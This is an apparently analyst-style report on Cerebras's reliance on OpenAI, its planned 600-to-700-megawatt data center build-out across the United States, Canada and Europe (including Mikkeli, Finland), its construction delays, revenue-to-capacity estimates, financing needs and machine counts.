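Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* presents the OpenAI agreement as an answer to the "existential concentration risk" of relying on G42 and MBZUAI. The agreement reduced that reliance, but OpenAI now accounts for at least four fifths of contracted revenue. On December 5, 2026, Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that the OpenAI relationship was moving Cerebras's stock more than any technology partnership announced that month. Those partnerships included a multiyear collaboration with NVIDIA (2026), the dominant maker of AI chips.

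Feldman responds to this worry by saying that each large customer has led to the next. The order of events fits his claim, since G42 came first, followed by MBZUAI, OpenAI, AWS, Oracle and Microsoft. The claim is also plausible because a cautious buyer can see the machines working at scale for someone else before ordering any, and advance payments from one customer help Cerebras build machines for the next.

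The order of events is weak evidence that one caused another, though. AI companies were short of computing throughout 2026, and the cloud companies might have come to Cerebras anyway. G42 and MBZUAI were connected from the start, so going from one to the other shows little about how Cerebras wins unrelated customers. Feldman's argument is also about the number of large customers, and doesn't address the worry about how much each one buys. For OpenAI to fall below half of the backlog, the other customers would need more than $20 billion of contracts combined. At the end of September 2026, they had at most about $6 billion in the reported total. A very large contract with Microsoft or AWS could change this quickly, and Feldman's case will be much stronger if one appears in the 2027 figures.

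OpenAI's agreement also restricts Cerebras from selling certain products and services to competitors named in the agreement. Cerebras acknowledges that such restrictions may keep it from working with leading AI companies and limit its ability to diversify. The companies most likely to need hundreds of megawatts of fast inference are other developers of large AI models, so the restriction could rule out some of the best replacements for OpenAI.

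If OpenAI cut back, Cerebras could still reach 600 megawatts on schedule but have too few customers for it. Sales to AWS would bring in money but would not fill Cerebras's empty data centers, because Amazon uses its own. Cerebras would need new cloud customers quickly, since it would still be paying for the buildings. It could probably find them while computing remains scarce, but OpenAI would be most likely to cut back in a general slump in AI spending, when other customers would be cutting back too.

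## The data centers: signed, built and switched on

To fill its customers' orders, Cerebras needs buildings with enough power and cooling for its machines. In November 2026, it raised its contracted capacity for the end of 2027 from 600 to 700 megawatts but disclosed that it was behind schedule on its largest contract. 金融界's *Cerebras(CBRS.US)业绩及指引双双超预期* (2026) ("Cerebras's results and guidance both beat expectations") summarizes a Morgan Stanley note on both developments. Cerebras had plenty of chips and machines but was short of sites, power and finished buildings.

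### The named sites

On the August call, Feldman listed thirteen places where Cerebras had data centers running or under contract: six in the United States, four in Canada and three in Europe. For most, he gave only the place name, and he left out Oklahoma City, where the company also has a data center. In March 2025, the company had said that Santa Clara, Stockton and Dallas were already online, and that Minneapolis would follow in the second quarter of that year and Montreal in the third.

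| Place | Developer | Capacity | Promised date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, Stockton, Dallas | — | — | — | Online by March 2025 |
| Oklahoma City (not on Feldman's list) | — | — | — | Running by May 2026 |
| Minneapolis | — | — | Second quarter of 2025 | Running or contracted |
| Alabama, Denver | — | — | End of 2027 at the latest | Running or contracted |
| Montreal | WhiteFiber | 5 MW of IT power | Third quarter of 2025 | Running or contracted |
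| Manitoba, Saskatchewan, Toronto | — | — | End of 2027 at the latest | Some Canadian capacity due within months of November 2026 |
| France, Norway | — | Part of a planned 200 MW in Europe | First European capacity by the end of 2026 | Due within months of November 2026 |
| Finland (Mikkeli) | Compute Nordic Finland | 165 MW of IT power, in phases | No date announced | First 50 MW under construction in September 2026 |

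Bit Digital, whose data center business later became WhiteFiber, announced in April 2025 that it was preparing a building in Saint-Jérôme, north of Montreal, to supply Cerebras with 5 megawatts of IT power. That is less than 1% of Cerebras's 600-megawatt target.

Adding these 5 megawatts to the 200 planned for Europe gives 205, about a third of the 600 megawatts that Cerebras reported in August. That total already includes Mikkeli, which is part of the European plan. The other 395 megawatts or so would have to come mostly from the American and Canadian sites. The capacity announced by those sites' landlords might account for some of it.

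According to ServerNews, more than 75% of Cerebras's planned capacity for 2027 will be outside the United States. If that share applies to all 700 megawatts, at least 525 will be abroad and no more than 175 at the American sites. Subtracting the 200 megawatts planned for Europe from the 525 leaves roughly 325 for Canada, nearly half the total. Cerebras was still finalizing a contract for its first South American site, in São Paulo, so that site shouldn't count as signed.

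This estimate for Canada is too high if the European plan has grown since July. Even so, the Canadian sites probably matter more to the 2027 target than the much better publicized site in Finland. WhiteFiber accounts for only 5 of the 325 megawatts, so Cerebras must have far larger sites elsewhere in Canada if these figures are right.

### 200 megawatts in Europe

Cerebras (2026) announced its European plan in Paris on July 9. It intended to open its first European capacity by the end of 2026, build quickly in France and the Nordic countries, and reach 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. Part of this capacity would serve OpenAI.

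The opening date had slipped by about a year. In March 2025, Cerebras planned to open a European data center in the fourth quarter of that year. By mid-November 2026, the French and Norwegian sites were due "in the coming months," so one could still open by the end of December.

Some of the 200 megawatts may not have been under contract when Cerebras announced them. In July, Datacenter Forum quoted Feldman saying the company was "contracting significant capacity for 2027," with sites planned in Norway and Finland. This suggests that Cerebras was still negotiating a month before it reported its 600-megawatt total.

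### Mikkeli

On September 1, 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced that it would take 165 megawatts in a data center in Mikkeli, a small city in southeastern Finland. Compute Nordic Finland is developing the data center and will operate it. Capacity will rise in phases, from 50 megawatts to 80 and then to 165. Cerebras is the tenant and therefore depends on another company's construction schedule, although the headline *Cerebras Begins Construction Of 165MW Data Center In Mikkeli, Finland* (Oladimeji, 2026) makes it sound like the builder.

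The agreement is firmer than a letter of intent and consists of several service orders. Each order lasts seven years, while OpenAI commits to each batch of computing for three to five years. If Cerebras uses Mikkeli for OpenAI, it will need a new customer for the last few years or a further commitment from OpenAI.

The project was also well advanced before Cerebras announced it. w.media's *Compute Nordic gets permission to build 212 MW data center in Finland* (2026) reported in January that the developer had construction permits and signed power agreements for 212 megawatts of IT capacity. Cerebras has taken just over three quarters of that capacity.

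Ramboll, an engineering consultancy, estimated the investment at €1.0 billion to €1.7 billion for the full 165 megawatts, or roughly €6 million to €10 million per megawatt. This almost certainly excludes the computers, since a megawatt of Cerebras machines costs around $20 million. A late building is so expensive for Cerebras partly because machines worth more than the building can sit in storage until it is ready.

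#### Was Mikkeli part of the August total?

Cerebras announced its Mikkeli site three weeks after it reported more than 600 megawatts, and did not make clear whether that total included the site. The total appears to have included at least part of Mikkeli's capacity. Feldman listed Finland among the locations on the August 12 call, according to Webull's summary, and Mikkeli is the only Finnish site that Cerebras has announced in detail.

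The November total also makes it unlikely that Cerebras added all of Mikkeli's 165 megawatts to its end-of-2027 total after August. That would have raised the total from 600 megawatts to at least 765, unless Cerebras had lost capacity elsewhere, but it rose only to 700. The total alone doesn't rule out that Cerebras left Mikkeli out in August, because the increase of 100 megawatts could include Mikkeli's first 80, with the last phase due after 2027.

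Because the agreement is a series of orders, Cerebras could also have signed some before August 12 and others afterward. In any case, it would be a mistake to add 165 megawatts to the August figure and conclude that the company had 765 megawatts due by the end of 2027.

The European plan raises further doubt about the timing of Mikkeli's last phase. If all 165 of Mikkeli's megawatts were part of the 200 due by the end of 2027, France and Norway would together supply only 35, which seems little for a "rapid build-out" across France and the Nordics. If only Mikkeli's first 80 megawatts are due by then, the other two countries would supply 120, which is more plausible. Alternatively, Cerebras may have raised its European target without announcing it.

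### From a signed lease to a running machine

After Cerebras signs for a site, the site needs a grid connection, a building and cooling. Cerebras can then install its machines, and the customer has to accept them. Some of these steps can overlap. For example, the factory can make machines while builders pour concrete, but nobody can test the machines at full load until the site has working power and cooling.

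The grid connection is the hardest part to predict. A site that already has an agreement and a nearby substation may need only months of work, whereas a new high-voltage line can take years. Compute Nordic removed one of the largest risks by securing power for Mikkeli before September, but it still has to build the equipment that brings the power into the halls.

Another Finnish project shows how long building and installation can take. LUMI, a European supercomputing project, is converting a paper machine hall in Kajaani for its next computers. Construction began in January 2026, and the building is due to be ready in spring 2027. The computers arrive after that, and LUMI expects operations to begin at the end of 2027. The project would then take nearly two years from the start of construction to working machines, even though the building's outer shell already existed.

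If builders at Mikkeli waited for the permits, which Compute Nordic announced in January 2026, they must have started the first 50 megawatts between then and the beginning of September. At Kajaani's pace, the building would be ready between spring and the end of 2027, and the machines would be running between the end of 2027 and August 2028.

Cerebras should be able to install its machines faster than that. LUMI was still choosing its computers during construction, whereas Cerebras makes its own and can start using one hall while builders finish the next. If installation took three months instead of about eight, the first phase would be running between summer 2027 and spring 2028. It is therefore reasonable to expect the first 50 megawatts around the end of 2027, but having all 165 by then looks doubtful, because Compute Nordic would have to build the later phases largely in parallel with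 the first.

Cooling is harder for Cerebras than for a company that installs ordinary GPU racks. Xie and colleagues report that a CS-3 needs about 4 liters of coolant per minute for each kilowatt, while Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 racks is based on about 1.5. Most existing cooling units are too small for the CS-3's flow, so the operator has to install larger ones, with bigger pumps and pipes. A hall that a landlord has fitted out for Nvidia's machines may be no use to Cerebras without this work.

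The CS-4 should ease the problem. Before its launch, Xie and colleagues expected it to need only 1.5 to 1.7 liters of coolant per minute for each kilowatt, which would let Cerebras use much more standard cooling equipment. Cerebras plans to switch from the CS-3 to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027, in time for most of the new sites. But a landlord who ordered cooling for CS-3s in 2026 may have bought equipment that the CS-4 doesn't need.

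Customer acceptance should take weeks rather than months if the machines work. The capacity counts as delivered only after the customer has checked that the service is fast and reliable enough. Because acceptance is the last step, any delay caused by problems found in the tests can't be made up later.

### The delay disclosed in November

The delay Cerebras disclosed in November arose before its machines were in place. Morgan Stanley had expected the first batch under the largest contract, evidently OpenAI's, to be fully running in early 2027. After the November results, it expected most of the new capacity to start arriving in mid-2027. Cerebras expects to catch up with the contract in the second half of 2027.

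ServerNews reports a more favorable timetable, with most of the planned capacity running by the middle of 2027. That would give Cerebras six months to absorb further delays. But if most sites only start opening in June, any that slips by six months will miss the target. The later date fits better with the rest of the evidence, because Cerebras would hardly need the second half of the year to catch up if most of its capacity were already running. Morgan Stanley also lowered its forecast for 2027 cloud revenue because of the delay.

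Even after that, the bank expected about 500 megawatts of cloud capacity to be operating in the second half of 2027, well short of the 700 under contract. If deliveries to OpenAI are spread evenly, OpenAI would be due about 500 megawatts by the end of that year, which could leave nothing for other cloud customers.

OpenAI and Cerebras can each cancel the affected part of the contract if a shortfall lasts at least 90 days. Neither had done so by November. Cerebras estimated that less than 5% of the committed capacity could become cancellable in 2026, which is less than 38 megawatts if the percentage refers to OpenAI's 750 megawatts.

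This estimate is less reassuring than it seems, because only capacity due by about the beginning of October can be 90 days late before the year ends. If Cerebras owed OpenAI a large batch on December 31, 2026, the parties could start canceling it at the end of March 2027, well before most of the new sites are due to open. So the amount at risk could grow considerably in the spring.

### Many mid-sized sites

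Cerebras is spreading its machines over many smaller sites, while some AI companies are building campuses that will draw a gigawatt or more. Smaller sites suit inference well because each copy of a model can answer requests on its own. Training a very large model requires thousands of processors to exchange results constantly, so they work best close together. Even a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro needs only about a megawatt of Cerebras machines per copy, so a 50-megawatt site could run about 50 copies without having to communicate with another site.

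Spreading capacity across many sites lets Cerebras use buildings that are too small for a training campus. It also helps meet OpenAI's contract, which requires capacity in several data centers, and it means a delay at any one site does less damage. In November 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, lowered its revenue forecast after an outside developer fell behind at a single important data center, as SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave’s stock wavers on data center delay and lower revenue forecast* (2025) reported.

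Spreading capacity across several sites makes a total failure less likely but makes it harder to have everything ready on time. For example, if Cerebras needed 600 megawatts and signed for twelve 50-megawatt sites, each with an independent 80% chance of being on time, the chance of all twelve being on time would be 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%. A single 600-megawatt campus with the same odds would have an 80% chance of meeting the target and a 20% chance of having nothing ready by the deadline.

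Cerebras is much more likely to reach 600 megawatts if it signs for more capacity than it needs. With fourteen such sites, or 700 megawatts, two can be late, and the chance of success rises from 7% to about 45%. These odds are invented, but they show why the increase to 700 megawatts in November was useful even if Cerebras only meant to run 600. The benefit disappears if it has promised customers the full 700.

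The calculation also assumes that delays are independent between sites, which is probably too optimistic. If transformers or electricians are scarce everywhere, many sites will be late at once. Cerebras attributed its delay to sites, power and buildings in general, which seems more like a shared problem than one limited to a single site.

Cerebras is willing to use smaller sites, but the shortage of space still affects it. "Buildings are the limiting factor," Feldman said in June, Dina reported. On that month's earnings call, the company described the search for capacity as a "dog fight," according to Converge Digest. Cerebras was then in early talks about sites in Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, Singapore, India and Indonesia. In November, the next site it was close to signing was in São Paulo, which was not among them, so early talks are a poor guide to where the company will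 build.

The shortage also led Cerebras to rent expensive temporary capacity. In August, it expected to open its own data centers in the fourth quarter and rely less on these rentals. By November, it expected no increase in capacity before December.

Distance matters more for Cerebras than for slower services. At 750 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes a little over half a second to write. A round trip between the eastern United States and Finland adds roughly a tenth of a second, which makes the wait about a fifth longer. A GPU service running at 50 tokens per second takes eight seconds to write the same answer, so the extra delay is barely noticeable. The delay is modest even for Cerebras, but more than three quarters of its planned capacity is abroad, so it may have to serve many American users from other countries. Canadian sites would shorten the delay.

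Mikkeli could also suffer from competition for builders and equipment, even though Compute Nordic already has its power agreements. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, is planning a 310-megawatt data center in Lappeenranta, in the same part of Finland, and wants to serve its first customers there in 2027. Converge Digest describes the data center as part of a wave of projects, to which Finland is responding by investing in nuclear power and the grid. New power plants and lines will take too long to help a site that has to open by the end of 2027.

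### How to tell whether a site is running

An announcement can show that a company has found a partner and wants a site, but it is weak evidence that the site will open. Cerebras once announced a 100-megawatt data center in Guyana, yet Guyana is not among the thirteen places that Feldman listed in August 2026. Mikkeli, where the first two phases total 80 megawatts, is further along. It has permits and power agreements, and construction is under way, but it cannot serve customers yet.

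Lease accounting is a better measure. Under American accounting rules, a lease starts when the landlord makes the space available to the tenant, which may be long after they sign. Companies disclose significant leases they have signed that have not yet started. If these commitments shrink while the leases on Cerebras's balance sheet grow, landlords are handing over space. If both grow, the company is also signing new leases. The figures are in dollars and cover leases of every kind, so they can't be converted directly into megawatts. A lease can also start while the hall is still empty.

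Outsiders can also estimate a site's power partly from satellite images. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centers, puts the IT power of a site in southern Norway at 42 megawatts. Epoch combined satellite images with company disclosures, press reports and a model that estimates power from the visible cooling equipment. Cerebras's mid-sized sites are large enough for the same method.

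Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras's Oklahoma City data center has a 6,000-ton chiller plant. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so the plant can remove about 21 megawatts. Since almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, the machines it cools can't draw much more than that. They may draw much less, because operators keep some chillers in reserve and often install them before the machines arrive.

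Cooling equipment visible from above therefore gives only an upper limit on live capacity. Knowing how much is running would require data on the site's electricity consumption or on how much work its customers are getting done. OpenAI's products provide an indirect clue. In November, Cerebras was technically able to run Ultrafast, the high-speed mode of OpenAI's models, including for the Astra model, but it did not have enough capacity for a full launch. If OpenAI makes that mode widely available in 2027, a good part of the missing capacity will probably have come online.

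## Quarterly results as a record of how fast capacity arrives

Cerebras does not regularly publish how much capacity it has running. But customers who reserve computing start paying when they receive it, so the company's cloud revenue gives a rough idea. By that measure, Cerebras added capacity quickly in the second quarter of 2026 and slowly in the third. To have 600 megawatts running by the end of 2027, it would have to add capacity several times faster than it did in either quarter.

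### Three quarters of revenue

Core revenue, Cerebras's own adjusted measure, is the most useful figure for tracking how fast capacity arrives. It leaves out the data center costs that customers reimburse and adds back the cost of customers' warrants, which standard accounting rules (GAAP) deduct from revenue. Cerebras (2026) reported core revenue of $191.3 million for the first quarter, its first full quarter after signing with OpenAI.

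| 2026 | Core revenue | Cloud | Hardware | Core gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $191.3 million | $79.8 million | $111.6 million | 46.5% |
| Second quarter | $209.9 million | $127.7 million | $82.1 million | 40.6% |
| Third quarter | $230.9 million | $144.9 million | $86.0 million | 38–40% (August forecast) |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | $310–330 million | — | — | — |

The cloud column matters most because hardware sales use none of the 600 megawatts. Cloud revenue rose 60% from the first quarter to the second, but only 13% from the second to the third. Weak demand probably doesn't explain the slowdown, given the large backlog and the shortage of sites.

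Strong hardware sales partly hid the slowdown. Third-quarter core revenue was $16 million above analysts' average forecast, while hardware revenue was $21 million above the average forecast for hardware, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) ("Cerebras's third-quarter core revenue of $230.9 million beats estimates"). If both averages come from the same analysts, cloud revenue was about $5 million lower than they expected.

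Analysts had also expected cloud to make up more of the year's revenue, about two thirds according to the consensus Kansal (2026) reported in June in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026*. Cloud made up 56% of core revenue in the first nine months. To reach two thirds for the year, it would have to bring in about $280 million in the fourth quarter, nearly twice as much as in the third.

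### From revenue to megawatts

If all cloud customers paid OpenAI's minimum price of $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year, Cerebras's cloud revenue would correspond to 36 to 48 megawatts in the first quarter, 57 to 77 in the second and 65 to 87 in the third. At the midpoints of these ranges, Cerebras would have added about 25 megawatts between the first two quarters and about 10 between the next two. It would need to add 105 megawatts per quarter to go from roughly 75 megawatts to 600 by the end of 2027.

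The same method suggests that OpenAI had received little of its order. Prior reported that OpenAI accounted for 34% of third-quarter revenue, or about $72 million. That corresponds to 32 to 43 megawatts, while an even delivery schedule would give OpenAI 250 megawatts by the end of 2026.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a third or more, because revenue is only an indirect measure of megawatts. Small customers probably pay more than OpenAI for the same computing; if so, Cerebras had fewer megawatts running than estimated. But machines that serve pay-as-you-go customers earn nothing while idle, so some live capacity may not appear in revenue. A site that opens in the last week of a quarter adds almost nothing to that quarter's revenue. Prices will also change as Cerebras installs faster machines, so converting revenue to megawatts this way will be less reliable in 2027.

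The balance sheet is a partial check on the capacity estimated from revenue. In its second-quarter release, Cerebras valued its property and equipment at $987 million on June 30. A megawatt of its machines costs between $12 million and $20 million, so the total would equal 49 to 81 megawatts if all of it were machines. The total also includes other equipment and excludes anything Cerebras rents, but the range is close to the revenue-based estimate for the same quarter.

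The value of the leases on Cerebras's balance sheet grew faster than revenue, from $249 million to $528 million in the first half of 2026. So landlords were evidently handing over space, although part of the increase may come from rented machines.

### Renting back its own machines

The machines that Cerebras rented back from customers in 2026 already had power and cooling, so it could use them for its cloud before its own sites were finished. In June, it warned that cloud margins would dip while it rented other companies' capacity and built its own sites, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

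The leaseback is expensive because the machine's owner paid full price and presumably wants rent that covers it, whereas Cerebras only has to recover the build cost of a machine it keeps for its own cloud. According to Zhitong Finance, the leaseback reduced second-quarter gross margin by about five percentage points. That is roughly $10 million on the quarter's revenue. Without the leaseback, core gross margin would have been about 45.6%, close to the first quarter's 46.5%, so the shortage of buildings explains nearly all of the drop.

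Cerebras's core gross margin was 40.6%, still above the company forecast of 36% to 38% that Dina reported in June. Margins fell mostly in the cloud business, from 53% in the first quarter to 42% in the second. Hardware margins fell by only about three points.

Management expected margins to reach their low point in the third quarter and recover in the fourth as Cerebras's own data centers opened. The third-quarter figures are consistent with that but don't confirm it. GAAP gross margin rose to 20% from 14% in the second quarter, but unusually large stock awards connected with the share offering had lowered the second-quarter figure. Adding back the warrant costs gives a core gross margin of about 34%, before a further adjustment for stock-based pay. If that adjustment was as large as in the second quarter, core gross margin was about 40%. The adjustment was probably smaller, which would put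 core gross margin a little below the second quarter's.

Management's August guidance for the full year implied that core gross margin would recover only to about 42% in the fourth quarter, below its first-quarter level.

### The fourth quarter

Cerebras's own sites were late and no new capacity was due before December, so the fourth quarter could include at most one month of extra cloud revenue. The company still forecast core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, above the $271 million that analysts expected and about $90 million more than in the third quarter.

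New data centers are unlikely to supply most of that $90 million. At OpenAI's minimum price, Cerebras would have to open 120 to 160 megawatts on December 1 to earn that much in one month. Hardware is a likelier source. If cloud revenue stays near $145 million, hardware would have to bring in $165 million to $185 million, about twice as much as in the third quarter. Wheatley quotes Feldman saying on the November call that long waits for GPUs and their higher prices create an opportunity for Cerebras, particularly in selling machines.

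A strong fourth quarter would therefore be weak evidence that the data centers are catching up. Cloud revenue would be better evidence, especially in the first quarter of 2027, when any site that opened in December would contribute for the full quarter. Cerebras had not reported its fourth-quarter results by December 5, 2026, so it was too early to tell whether margins had recovered.

### Tripling revenue in 2027

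In November, Feldman said Cerebras expected to triple its revenue in 2027, 24/7 Wall St. reported. That is slightly weaker than August's "more than triple," but Cerebras had since raised its 2026 forecast, so the implied 2027 revenue went up.

Core revenue for the first three quarters was $632 million. Adding the fourth-quarter forecast brings the year to between $942 million and $962 million, which matches the company's full-year forecast of $940 million to $960 million. Three times the full-year forecast is about $2.85 billion. Prior reported that analysts expect roughly $3 billion.

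The capacity this requires depends on how much of the money comes from hardware. If the fourth quarter goes as described above, hardware will bring in about $450 million in 2026. The table assumes that Cerebras begins 2027 with 75 megawatts earning revenue and later jumps to 500 in one step. In each row, the earlier date goes with OpenAI's lower yearly price and the later date with the higher one.

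| Hardware revenue in 2027 | Cloud revenue needed | Average capacity over the year | 500 MW must be running by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million (no growth) | $2.4 billion | 270–360 MW | End of April to mid-July |
| $900 million (doubled) | $1.95 billion | 220–290 MW | Late June to end of August |

Morgan Stanley estimates that about 500 megawatts will arrive in the second half of 2027, but doesn't specify when in those six months. If nearly all of that capacity is ready by early July, Cerebras can triple its revenue in most of these cases. If it arrives evenly between July and December, capacity would average only about 180 megawatts for the year, and cloud revenue would be $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion. If hardware sales also doubled, total revenue would be at most $2.5 billion.

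The plan and the delay are therefore barely compatible. Cerebras could make up a shortfall, because OpenAI may be paying more than the minimum price used here and machines in Amazon's data centers should start earning money early in 2027. If the Amazon sales are large, Cerebras could triple its revenue and still be far from 600 live megawatts.

Cerebras could also meet its capacity target but miss its revenue plan by a wide margin, if the 600 megawatts came online in December 2027. Results for the third quarter of 2027 should show whether capacity is arriving early enough to meet the revenue plan, since 500 megawatts running throughout that quarter would bring in $830 million to $1.1 billion from the cloud alone.

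### Paying for the machines

Equipment for 600 megawatts would cost about $12 billion, based on Xie and colleagues' rough figure of more than $20 million per megawatt. Cerebras already has machines for perhaps 75 megawatts, so the rest would cost about $10.5 billion.

The estimate of $20 million per megawatt may be too high if it is closer to a selling price, because Cerebras builds its own machines. In the second quarter, its core gross margin on hardware was 39%, so building a machine cost it about 61% of the selling price. At that ratio, the cost to Cerebras would be about $12 million per megawatt, or $6.4 billion for the remaining 525 megawatts. Neither estimate includes buildings, and some of the space will hold AMD's racks, which Cerebras has to buy.

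Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. At $12 million to $20 million per megawatt, that is enough for 27 to 45 megawatts. To buy the rest of the 600 megawatts between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, it would have to spend $1.1 billion to $1.75 billion per quarter, or four to six times its first-half rate. A sharp rise in capital spending would be an early sign that the expansion is on schedule, since Cerebras has to build the machines before earning anything from them.

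Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, most of it from the share offering, although $685 million of that was restricted. It could also borrow up to $850 million from a group of banks to acquire data centers faster, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*. These funds and the credit line total about $9.4 billion, which would cover the machines at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

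Customers will contribute less new cash than their orders suggest. OpenAI's reimbursements for data center costs are small and don't cover machines. The $1 billion OpenAI lent Cerebras is already in the company's cash balance, and if Cerebras repays it with computing, it will receive no new money for that computing. The business used $47 million of cash in the first half of 2026, not counting capital spending. If revenue does triple in 2027 at a 40% gross margin, gross profit would be about $1.1 billion, and Cerebras would still have to pay for research and overhead out of that.

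Either cost would give Cerebras a reason for the financing review that Feldman mentioned in November. At the lower cost, Cerebras can probably afford the machines for 600 megawatts, but it would have little left for buildings and for the capacity it owes OpenAI in 2028. At the higher cost, it would need to raise more money just to buy the machines.

### The case against the plan, and management's answer

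Investors worry most about the gap between construction and revenue. Cerebras pays for machines, rent and staff before a site earns anything, and for longer if the site is late. Its shares fell more than 18% in early trading after the August results, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026). Analysts cut their price targets, and Morgan Stanley raised the question of whether Cerebras could carry out its capacity expansion.

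Thin margins make the gap more dangerous. OpenAI will pay about $27 million per megawatt over the life of each batch. If the machines cost $20 million per megawatt, $7 million is left for everything else, including any building costs that OpenAI doesn't reimburse. If they cost $12 million, $15 million is left.

Management's long-term target is a gross margin above 60%. At OpenAI's minimum price, Cerebras would have to keep its total cost of revenue below about $11 million per megawatt, so even the cheaper machines would be too expensive if it had to write them off within one contract. It could still reach the target by charging more for newer systems or by renting the machines out again after a contract ends.

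Management says that the low margins are temporary and that 2026 is a year of preparation for delivering the backlog. The leaseback supports this, since it accounts for most of the second-quarter decline and should end once Cerebras has enough space of its own. After hardware sales fell 23% from a year earlier, Feldman told the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in August that such sales naturally go up and down. The third-quarter core operating margin also supports management's view, since it was −14% and Cerebras had forecast about −24%.

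The company also reported a core net profit of $29.8 million for that quarter, according to 凤凰网's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) ("Nvidia rival jumps more than 18% after hours on good news"). But an operating margin of −14% is a loss of about $32 million, so roughly $62 million must have come from elsewhere, probably mostly interest on the money from the share offering. That income will shrink as Cerebras spends the money on machines.

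The shares rose almost 18% in late trading after the November results. They rose about 26% on December 1, when Cerebras announced its partnership with Nvidia, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). They fell almost 18% three days later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. The December moves affect how easily Cerebras can pay to equip its buildings, though they had nothing to do with construction progress.

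The shares closed at $105.36 on December 4, well below the offering price of $185. To raise $2 billion at that price, Cerebras would have to issue 19 million new shares, compared with 11 million at the offering price. Borrowing is probably more attractive, but lenders would look closely at Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI. If OpenAI's sales stay weak, Cerebras may have to pay more for its loans, even if every data center opens on time.

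## How many machines and how much electricity 600 megawatts means

The full 600 megawatts could power about 4,600 of Cerebras's newest racks, which would hold nearly 14,000 wafers in total. The actual number will be lower because older machines, ordinary servers, AMD's GPUs and possibly cooling will also use some of the power.

### Power per machine

Cerebras has described the CS-4's electrical design in detail but has not given its power draw in kilowatts. According to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), each wafer receives nearly twice as much power as before and can draw on up to 30 power supplies, each running at up to 277 volts on a 30-amp circuit breaker. Multiplying these figures gives an upper limit of about 250 kilowatts per wafer. The real draw must be much lower, because this limit includes backup supplies and safety margins.

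Xie and colleagues estimate that a rack of three wafers draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, and The Next Web cites an estimate of 120 to 140 by The Register, a technology news site. The midpoint of both ranges is 130 kilowatts, or about 43 per wafer. That is about 1.9 times the 23 kilowatts Xie and colleagues give for a CS-3, which fits Cerebras's "nearly twice," although the estimators may have started from the CS-3 figure and doubled it.

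The power figures for the CS-3 and CS-4 cover slightly different equipment. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras has moved the pumps and heat exchangers out of the rack in the CS-4. The electricity this equipment uses counts as IT power in a hall of CS-3s but as overhead in a hall of CS-4s. A site that switched to the CS-4 could therefore report a slightly higher PUE without using any more power.

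The 125 to 135 kilowatts is also a thermal design power, the most heat the rack's cooling has to handle in normal use. Data center operators usually reserve that much power for each rack, so it is the right figure for counting racks. It would overstate electricity use, because racks rarely run at their maximum all the time.

### From megawatts to machines

The table uses 130 kilowatts for a CS-4 rack and 23 for a CS-3. Each row shows how many machines would fit if Cerebras installed only that model.

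| Assumption | Power left for Cerebras machines | CS-4 racks | Wafers in those racks | Or CS-3 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW of IT power, all for Cerebras machines | 600 MW | 4,600 | 13,800 | 26,000 |
| 600 MW of IT power, 10% for servers and networking | 540 MW | 4,200 | 12,500 | 23,500 |
| 600 MW of IT power, a third for GPUs | 400 MW | 3,100 | 9,200 | 17,400 |
| 600 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.25 | 480 MW | 3,700 | 11,100 | 20,900 |
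| Facility power, 10% of IT power for servers, a third of the rest for GPUs | 288 MW | 2,200 | 6,600 | 12,500 |

The 10% for servers and networking is an assumption, with some support from Xie and colleagues. They estimate that 40 Cerebras systems draw about one megawatt. At 23 kilowatts each, the systems themselves would use 920 kilowatts, leaving 8% for everything else.

The share for GPUs is much less certain. Futurum expects AMD's Helios rack to draw about 240 to 250 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as a CS-4. Giving GPUs a third of the power would mean about one Helios rack for every four CS-4s. The best ratio of GPUs to CS-4s depends on the length of customers' prompts relative to the answers. Xie and colleagues warn that an operator fixes this ratio when it orders the hardware, while customers' habits keep changing. If Cerebras bought too many GPUs, some of its power would go to underused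 racks.

A third is probably too high for the whole fleet, since Cerebras can serve many customers without GPUs. Fewer wafers also wouldn't necessarily reduce output, because each wafer could run only decode.

The fleet at the end of 2027 will include several generations of machine. If about 75 megawatts of CS-3s were already running in late 2026 and CS-4s filled the other 525, there would be about 3,300 CS-3 wafers and 12,100 CS-4 wafers. The total of 15,400 is higher than in the table's first row because CS-3s use less power per wafer. Some CS-5s should also be running by then. If their wafers draw more power than the CS-4's, fewer wafers will fit within 600 megawatts.

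A count like this can rule out an impossible claim, such as 10,000 CS-4 racks running on 600 megawatts, but it isn't evidence that Cerebras has built or installed any of the machines.

With 600 megawatts, Cerebras could run 26,000 CS-3s, which would fill 13,000 racks at two per rack, or 4,600 racks of CS-4s. Racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips should draw about as much power as Helios racks, so 600 megawatts would run only about 2,450 of them. A hall wired for those racks has more than enough power at each position for a CS-4, but Cerebras would need nearly twice as many positions to use all of the hall's power.

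### Can Cerebras make enough machines?

Cerebras would need about 12,100 more wafers to fill the remaining 525 megawatts with CS-4s. Making them between October 2026 and the end of 2027 would require about 800 a month.

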